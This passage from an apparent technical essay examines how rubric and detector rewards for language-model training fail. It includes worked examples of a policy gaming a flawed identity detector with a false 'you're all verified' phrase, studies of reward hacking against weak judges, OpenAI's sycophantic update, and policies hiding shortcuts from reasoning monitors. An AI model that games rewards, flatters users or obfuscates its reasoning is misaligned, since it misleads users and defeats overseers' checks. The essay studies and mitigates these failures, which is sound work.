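which is 0.01 for 20 equal positive weights. But an output with one serious fault then scores 0.95 even if every verdict is correct. The sum tolerates detector errors for the same reason that it tolerates faults: no single verdict counts for much.

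### Ten turns with an unverified customer

Under a temporal rule, one wrong verdict can affect everything that follows. The refund desk's rule forbids a refund until the agent has verified the customer. Suppose the identity detector runs on every turn and wrongly reports a verification on 3% of them. After the first false report, the rule permits a refund for the rest of the conversation.

If the agent issues a refund on the tenth turn without ever verifying the customer, and the errors are independent, the chance that an earlier mistake (or one on that turn) excuses the refund is

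$$1-0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

The refund detector can also fail. If it misses 2% of refunds, the breach passes unless both detectors work, so the chance rises to $1-0.97^{10}\times 0.98$, or about 28%. Longer conversations make this worse:

| Turns up to the refund | Identity detector wrongly fires at least once | Breach passes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 27.7% |
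| 20 | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| 40 | 70.4% | 71.0% |

A breach that passes the rule doesn't always earn a reward, because the reward machine described earlier gives one only when it registers a refund, and it can miss refunds. It would give the full reward to about 25.7% of these ten-turn breaches.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) automates this kind of calculation. In its example, a car must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is on the pavement, and must not stop otherwise. The method starts with a table of how often the car's classifier confuses a pedestrian, another object and an empty pavement. This table is used to build a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current one. Existing software then calculates how likely the car is to obey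 the rule.

The method would also work for the refund desk, but it has the same weakness as the table above, because the chain treats classification errors at different steps as independent.

### Errors that occur together

Real mistakes often have a cause that persists across turns. The identity detector might misfire whenever a customer's email signature includes a zip code, and the signature appears in every message. If 3% of conversations have such a signature and the detector never misfires otherwise, its error rate is still 3% of turns, but now only 3% of ten-turn breaches are excused, or 4.9% when the refund detector's misses are included. If no conversation ever had more than one misfire, the identity detector's misfires alone would excuse 30% of ten-turn breaches. An audit that reports only "3% of turns" is therefore consistent with the identity detector excusing anywhere from 3%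 to 30% of these breaches.

Clustering helps here because a single misfire can excuse the refund, but it does harm when the company relies on one detector to catch what another misses. Suppose two disclosure detectors each miss 2% of disclosures. If their misses were independent, both would miss a given disclosure 0.04% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both would miss it about 0.8% of the time, 20 times as often.

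That correlation is realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula given earlier for averaging correlated verdicts, the nine provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may reflect disputed labels, but grouping the items by difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall relative to independent judges.

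*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors. A company therefore can't multiply its detectors' miss rates together unless it has measured how often they fail on the same conversation. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) sets a similar condition for autonomous vehicles, where a guarantee for the perception component alone is enough if its failures are unrelated to those of other components.

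### Reward machines with unreliable predicates

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments with reward machines to show what happens when a system treats repeated readings as independent. In one small gridworld, a robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. It can't tell whether it has found gold, and has only an estimate of the chance that each square contains some. If it goes to the depot without gold, the attempt ends with no reward.

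One method updates the robot's belief after every dig as if each dig were a new, independent chance. If the robot thinks a square has a 30% chance of containing gold, its belief that it now has gold after $k$ digs there is

$$1-0.7^k$$

Treating each dig in a square as an independent 30% chance of gold gives a 51% chance of finding any after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct figure stays at 30%, because either every dig in that square yields gold or none does. Robots trained with the independence assumption usually dug in the same square repeatedly and performed poorly. A version that counted only the first dig in each square was much more robust to wrong estimates.

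Rounding each estimate to yes or no avoids this inflation but causes other failures. In a driving task, the agent could see the traffic light only when it drove forwards. Since the light was usually green, the estimate for an unseen light rounded to "not red", which gave the agent an incentive to reverse through the crossing.

The repeated digging earned the robot no extra reward, because the errors in these experiments affected only its belief about its progress, while the training reward came from the correct labels. If the reward had come from that inflated belief, each extra dig could have earned the robot more. At the refund desk the detectors supply the reward, so the company has more reason to worry than these results alone suggest.

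Counting only the first dig works when a program can recognise that two situations are the same, which is easy on a grid but hard in a conversation. Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network to estimate the reward machine's current state from everything the agent had seen so far. In all four test environments, policies that used this network did about as well as policies given the correct labels. In a simulated kitchen, the method that assumed independence often left a cleaning robot waiting outside while its estimated probability that someone had done the chores rose towards 1.

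For the refund desk, the equivalent would be a detector that reads the whole conversation and detects whether the agent has verified the customer yet. This removes the ten separate chances to misfire. The detector is also less narrow, because it has to read more text and track the order of events. Someone also has to label the correct state for its training data, which Li and colleagues note may be difficult when some changes of state are very rare.

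Other researchers have also learned the rule itself from unreliable labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses each sensor's sensitivity and specificity to calculate how likely each predicate is to be true. The program then searches for a small reward machine that fits the recorded attempts, giving less weight to uncertain ones, and searches again when a new attempt doesn't fit. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends this to continuous environments and neural-network policies. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines, and better than a network with memory but no reward machine.

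These methods depend on a reliable signal from elsewhere. The 2024 version assumes that the predicates are independent given the sensor readings, and that the agent learns with certainty when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded. The refund desk has no such signal, because the detectors are being built to find out whether a conversation went well. A learned rule is also another component for the auditor to check.

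### Easy criteria can pay for a missed one

Accurate verdicts don't help if the rule combines them badly. In a weighted sum, an output can fail the most important criterion and make up the points on easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation and measures it in medical advice.

In one study, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of criteria from medical checklists. They then measured its score on similar detailed criteria (coverage) and its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training (appropriateness), such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose, but appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

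The study then changed the reward in several ways:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
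| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping puts related criteria together, such as those for ruling out an emergency, and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

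This changes the incentive in, for example, a rubric with three easy criteria that the policy meets 90% of the time each and a critical one that it meets 10% of the time. In an equally weighted sum, meeting any criterion adds 0.25. If all four form one group and the policy meets them independently, meeting an easy criterion adds an average of $0.9\times0.9\times0.1$, or about 0.08, while meeting the critical one adds $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

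Tripling the critical weights probably failed because so many points were still available from other criteria. The study classed only 13.5% of criteria as critical. If all criteria started with equal weights, the others would still have supplied roughly three fifths of the points.

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording. This is good evidence that summing the scores caused part of the damage, but summing didn't cause all of it. The groups' scores are still added together, so one group can compensate for another, and even the best grouped policy scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. All the scores come from a language model, which agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another.

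The results aren't evidence for narrow verdicts either. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave a single overall score worked as well as the rewritten groups. With the grouped rewards, the judge gives one verdict on several requirements, so they reduce compensation by making the questions less narrow.

The effect also depends on the subject. Dialogue showed the same pattern as medicine. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. In creative and other writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the ordinary sum.

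### Strict rules magnify false alarms

Requiring an answer to pass every criterion in a group can also deny credit to good answers. Dash and colleagues' smaller judge has a false-alarm rate of 12.7%. If its errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass a group of six criteria only 44% of the time.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked which criteria depend on others. For example, an answer should get credit for using evidence only if its facts are right. Cancelling the dependent credit whenever the judge marked the prerequisite as unmet worked worse than a plain sum. It lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 64.0 for one policy and from 66.6 to 64.1 for another.

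Their softer rule reduces the credit in proportion to the doubt. For a criterion with one prerequisite, it is

$$\hat q_i = p_i\,\big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's probability for the criterion, $\hat q_j$ is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. Suppose the refund desk's judge is certain that the agent issued a refund but gives only a 10% chance that the agent verified the customer. With $\lambda=0.2$, the setting for a strong prerequisite, the refund earns 28% of its usual credit. This rule raised the two averages to 72.6 and 73.9.

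The two studies applied strict rules differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge gave one verdict for a whole group, whereas Lv and colleagues' hard rule combined separate verdicts, so false alarms could accumulate. On human-labelled cases, their hard rule kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while their soft rule kept 65%. However, the soft rule still gives an unverified refund some credit, which a company might find unacceptable.

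The dependencies also need an audit. Two annotators judged 91.7% of 180 sampled dependencies valid, but this check couldn't detect dependencies that the system had failed to mark.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It explained the episode more cautiously than people sometimes do when they cite it as proof that good components can make a bad reward.

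According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests small training changes independently, then combines them in one model and evaluates that model before release. The update discussed there included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among them a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

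OpenAI published no weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal lowers the score of a flattering reply by 0.4 and the user ratings raise it by 0.6. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the reward by −0.2. With equal weights, it changes the reward by +0.1, so training now encourages flattery even though each signal scores replies as before.

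But the episode is weak evidence about narrow detectors. Users' ratings are closer to a holistic judgement than to an answer to one clear question. Even on their own, these ratings can favour agreeable replies, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the fault may have been in this one component. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

The case also shows that tests of the whole can miss problems. OpenAI tested the combined model, and both its evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

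### Testing the combination and checking the rule

In programming, an integration test checks how components work together. One way to run such a test on a reward is to apply CheckList's directional tests to the combined score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. The table shows the average change in reward.

| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups |
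|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase raised each reward by about 1 point, so changes this small mean little. The weighted sum rose substantially for a mere mention and barely fell when the most important advice was removed. A developer could have found both problems before training anything. The test also exposes a weakness in the grouped version, which penalised the missing advice no more than the sum did, possibly because many of the answers had already failed the relevant group.

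At the refund desk, a tester could write 598 conversations in which the agent refunds an unverified customer, and run the complete reward on each. If none of them passes, the false-pass rate for such conversations is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The conversations must be independent and resemble real breaches in length and content, but the tester doesn't have to assume anything about whether errors repeat from turn to turn. A tester can run the paired version of this test on a holistic reward model.

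An auditor can also check an explicit rule against every combination of verdicts, which a holistic model doesn't allow. Three yes-or-no verdicts have only eight combinations, and 20 have about a million, so a program can calculate the weighted sum for all of them. To see whether easy criteria can outweigh a critical one, the auditor compares the critical criterion's weight with the total of the others. With 20 criteria, if the other 19 are weighted equally, the critical one needs more than 19 times the weight of each. For a temporal rule, a program can search the reward machine for any sequence of verdicts in which an unverified refund earns a reward.

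If the search finds none, any unverified refund that earns a reward must involve a wrong verdict. The union bound then limits how often this can happen, based on the detectors' error rates for whole conversations. With three detectors that are each wrong on at most 0.5% of such conversations, the limit is 1.5%. Audited parts can therefore support a sound claim about the combined reward, but the claim covers only the requirements written into the rule, so an undeserved refund to a verified customer would still earn full marks.

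## Whether the audit holds once a policy is trained on the reward

An audit measures a detector's errors on a set of outputs, usually ones the policy produced before training. Training then shifts the outputs towards whatever the reward overrates, so the measured error rate may no longer apply, even though the detector hasn't changed.

### How a miss rate can rise while the detector stays the same

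Suppose the refund desk's identity detector has one flaw. It outputs "verified" whenever the agent writes "Thanks, you're all verified", even if the agent checked nothing. Before training, the agent verifies customers properly in 60% of conversations and skips the check in 40%. It uses the phrase in one of every 400 conversations where it skips the check. The detector therefore misses 0.25% of skipped checks, and an auditor could correctly report that it passes fewer than one unverified customer in 200.

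A skipped check earns 1 if the agent uses the phrase and 0 if the detector catches it. A proper check earns 0.9 on average, because some customers can't find their details and leave without a refund. Under the training objective given earlier, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point.

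| | Before training | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.02$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent verifies properly | 60% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 80.2% | 2.7% |
| Agent skips the check, detector catches it | 39.9% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent skips the check and uses the phrase | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 19.8% | 97.3% |
| Detector's miss rate | 0.25% | 27% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Average reward | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

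Moderate training helps a lot here. At $\beta=0.1$ the agent almost always verifies the customer, and the miss rate is 98% mainly because training has removed the breaches that the detector catches. When training is less constrained, the agent starts using the phrase instead. The average reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this switch.

A holistic reward model that overrated the phrase would have the same effect, and researchers first measured the problem on holistic models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and trained policies on the smaller ones. As training went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score fitted the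 curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL distance from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and beyond that point more training makes the policy worse.

### Two judges followed through training

Rubric rewards can fail in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) traced the problem to individual verdicts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, they trained once with the cheap GPT-4o-mini judging the criteria and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

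A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades were not part of the reward, so the policy was not directly trained to raise them.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject. They picked out the new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

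$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)} J_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. If a policy gains new credits with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 5, the exploitation rate is 50%.

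| | GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Medical policy's HealthBench score: start, peak, step 450 | 21.4, 29.3, 27.7 | 21.4, 31.9, 31.6 |

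By the end of training, the panel was rejecting nearly two thirds of the new credits that the weak judge gave the medical policy. This rate leaves out credits the policy already had, so it isn't the share of the policy's total reward that was false. By the panel's scoring, the policy rose from 24.6% of the available points to 37.9%, then slipped to about 36% in the later steps, so training on the weak judge still left it better than it started.

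The starting figure of 39% probably includes some noise. A judge that makes random errors will change some verdicts from one check to the next, and new credits will include many of those errors. Noise could also explain part of the rise, since it makes up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But random errors alone can't easily explain why the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

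An audit before training would have identified the better judge but understated how much the choice mattered. The judges differed by 9 to 16 points in agreement, but the weaker one gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training. With the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed roughly level throughout training, so its audit remained much more reliable.

The panel isn't a perfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro F1. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, so it was as close to the experts as the panel was. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, the panel may be wrong, so some of the strong judge's 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge agreed less with the experts, scoring 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in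 science, which supports the main contrast between the two training judges. Each setting had only one training run, so another run might give somewhat different rates.

### The mistakes that the policies exploited

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort all 53,447 wrong credits by the reason the training judge went wrong. Three kinds of mistake came up again and again:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
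- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer left unsaid. For example, a criterion might ask for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the answer gave only the recommendation.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the exact claim that the criterion required.

These proportions hardly changed during training and hardly differed between the two judges. That's encouraging for an auditor, because training mostly produced more of the mistakes the judges were already making. A tester could write test cases for all three kinds of mistake before training starts, and splitting compound criteria should remove many of the first kind. But the categories are broad, so a policy could still find a new trick that fits one of them.

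### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Training with better verdicts did not improve the policy's answers by every measure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

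The same three models made both comparisons, so this difference doesn't come from a weak judge misreading the criteria. It points to a coverage gap. Without rubrics, the panel rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
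| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. They covered more of the rubric criteria but contained more false claims.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on content such as a named fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6% was on avoiding faults such as false statements or invented details. Faults are harder to cover than content because a rubric writer can't list every way an answer might mislead someone. Under such a rubric, an extra claim may earn credit if it is relevant and usually isn't penalized if it is false. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid.

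HealthBench's rubrics put more weight, 22.5%, on things to avoid. When the researchers repeated the comparison there, the trained policy won when judged with the rubric but lost when judged without it on 33% of prompts, compared with 70% for the original rubrics, excluding ties. Its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. These results fit the explanation, but the two sets also differ in other ways, and the policy had trained on only one of them. The researchers did not retrain with different rubric weights, so they describe the evidence as correlational. Some of the damage may also come from high scores on some criteria offsetting low scores on others.

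The judgement without rubrics was not neutral either, because the instructions told the panel to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. The panel also rated five separate qualities before giving its overall score, and no doctors checked which answers were better.

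Testing each criterion against gold labels can't reveal a gap like this, just as it couldn't reveal that the refund desk has no detector for undeserved refunds.

### An audit that predicted how training would fail

Mahmoud and colleagues had to use other models as their reference, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the right score exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks requests from a software agent, and the policy has to explain each decision. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether it contains personal data. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can try them all and work out which features determined a decision.

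If every request from an intern that contains personal data gets blocked, those two features are a sufficient reason for the block. If neither is enough alone, they are also a minimal one. A good explanation cites a minimal reason and nothing irrelevant. Its true score, before small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

$P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and $C$ is the largest share of any one minimal reason's features that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites all ten features has a perfect $C$ but a low $P$.

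The researchers then damaged this exact checker in seven ways, each meant to imitate a common shortcut in building rewards. Before training on a damaged checker, a developer can audit it with prepared explanations whose true scores are known. The audit measures the selection error, the chance that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. It also shows whether the checker's scores are too high or too low on average.

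A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps on each checker while the exact program scored every answer in the background. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, each comes from a separate run.

| Checker | Selection error | Scores on average | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | too high | 0.714 |
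| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only for the needed features, ignoring extra ones | 0.193 | too high | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | too low | 0.865 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.066 | too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats some similar features as the same | 0.036 | slightly too high | 0.844, 0.806 |

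Training on the two checkers that ignored irrelevant features led the policy to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of features cited per explanation rose from 5.1 to 8.6, and the checker gave nearly perfect scores. The checker that scored only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading made the reward noisy, and at a rate of 15% the policy ended up worse than it started. The last three checkers kept most pairs in the right order and did little or no harm.

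The audit predicted these outcomes fairly well when combined with a short trial run that measured how often all the answers to a prompt got the same score. It was also more accurate than the researchers' guess about the language-model judge. They expected the policy to exploit that judge because it had overrated the policy's first answers. But the judge ranked explanations well in the audit, and the policy trained on it did as well in the end as those trained on the exact program.

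They also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning how far the true score ended below the average for the exact program:

$$\text{damage} \approx k\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the answers' scores differed. The coefficient $k$ was 1.81 for checkers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that overrating is more dangerous than underrating and advise developers to err on the strict side.

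The raw results give weaker support for that advice. The checker that ignored extra features and the one with 15% misreading had almost the same selection error, and their policies finished with similar true scores. The overrating checker gets a larger coefficient because the damage occurred in half as many useful steps. In these two cases, the direction of the error indicated the kind of failure better than it indicated the total harm.

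The researchers also did the audit, and therefore the fit, after the first set of runs had finished. They then rebuilt the training code and tested eight more configurations, writing down their predictions beforehand. The checker that rewarded any sufficient set of features did damage in all ten of its new runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. The coefficient for overrating was again larger, but the estimate of how much larger was very imprecise.

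The size of the damage did not replicate. It was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs, compared with 0.218 in the original ones, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. No policy had more than 4 billion parameters, and several of the original results come from a single run. The audit gave similar readings on 14 real sets of access rules, but the task was too easy for training on it to test the predictions.

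The audit also had an advantage that a company may not have, because some of its prepared explanations cited every feature, which is the behaviour that training later encouraged. Without these padded explanations, the audit would have missed the main weakness of two checkers. In the refund example, a test set would likewise need transcripts in which the agent falsely claims to have verified someone. A pre-training audit stays valid for longer if its cases already include the behaviours that training is likely to encourage.

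### Detectors that also serve as monitors

Developers also use detectors to watch for bad behaviour, and training on a detector can make it less reliable for this purpose. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the reward penalises any mention of a shortcut, a policy can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

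Arunkumar and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues (2025) observed obfuscation when they optimised strongly against a model that reads explanations. Anyone who judged an obfuscating policy by its reasoning alone would think it had improved.

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says "we avoid training directly against our monitors" and that the company doesn't use their outputs as a training signal. A company with a good disclosure detector therefore has to choose between putting it in the reward, which will probably reduce disclosures, and keeping it out as an independent check on whatever other reward the company uses. It could use a separate detector for each purpose, but only if the two don't share blind spots.

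### Checking again during training

The most direct remedy is to repeat the audit on the policy's current outputs. In the refund example, an auditor who read 300 random conversations would find the misleading phrase about 26% of the time before training, 74% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, and almost always at $\beta=0.02$. An exploit gets easier to find as it spreads, provided that someone reads new outputs instead of just rerunning the old tests.

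In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers to a separate set of health prompts. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. If Sonnet were merely harsher, its scores would be lower throughout, but that alone wouldn't make them fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per word, so using it for every training reward would be expensive, but occasional checks are affordable. A developer who saves the policy at each check can go back to the version Sonnet scored highest.

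Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers measure how probable it finds the same answers with the rubric hidden:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

Both terms are averages per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judges' rewards peaked at or near the end of training. $\Delta$ can therefore be used to judge roughly when to stop training, but not to identify which criterion the policy has started to exploit. It also can't reveal a coverage gap, because it only measures progress towards answers that fit the rubric.

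Yang and colleagues' main proposal is to make the reward harder to exploit in the first place. Rubric dropout leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

$m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ counts in this step and 0 if not. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion adds no reward in steps that omit that criterion.

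For the 8-billion-parameter policies, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. It barely changed each policy's best score. The science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Each comparison uses only one run per setting.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises that to 50% and gave better results in both subjects. Dropout needs a reward with separate parts, which gives the detector design an advantage over a single holistic score. But a company may want to keep some detectors in every step, because leaving out the disclosure detector would let disclosures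 go unpenalized for that step.

Developers can also look for exploits before training. Policies trained with rubrics from RubricArmor, the attack-and-repair method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons with policies trained with rubrics written in other ways.

A holistic check may be the most useful way to find coverage gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues found theirs only because the panel also compared answers without the rubric. The refund desk could do the same by having experienced staff, or a holistic judge, compare conversations from before and after training. The most informative conversations would be those that the detectors score high and the holistic judge scores low. In some of these the holistic judge will be wrong, and others will contain a fault that nobody wrote a detector for. If the company then adds the holistic judge's score to the reward, the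 policy will start to exploit that judge's errors too, and the company will need a different judge for the next check.
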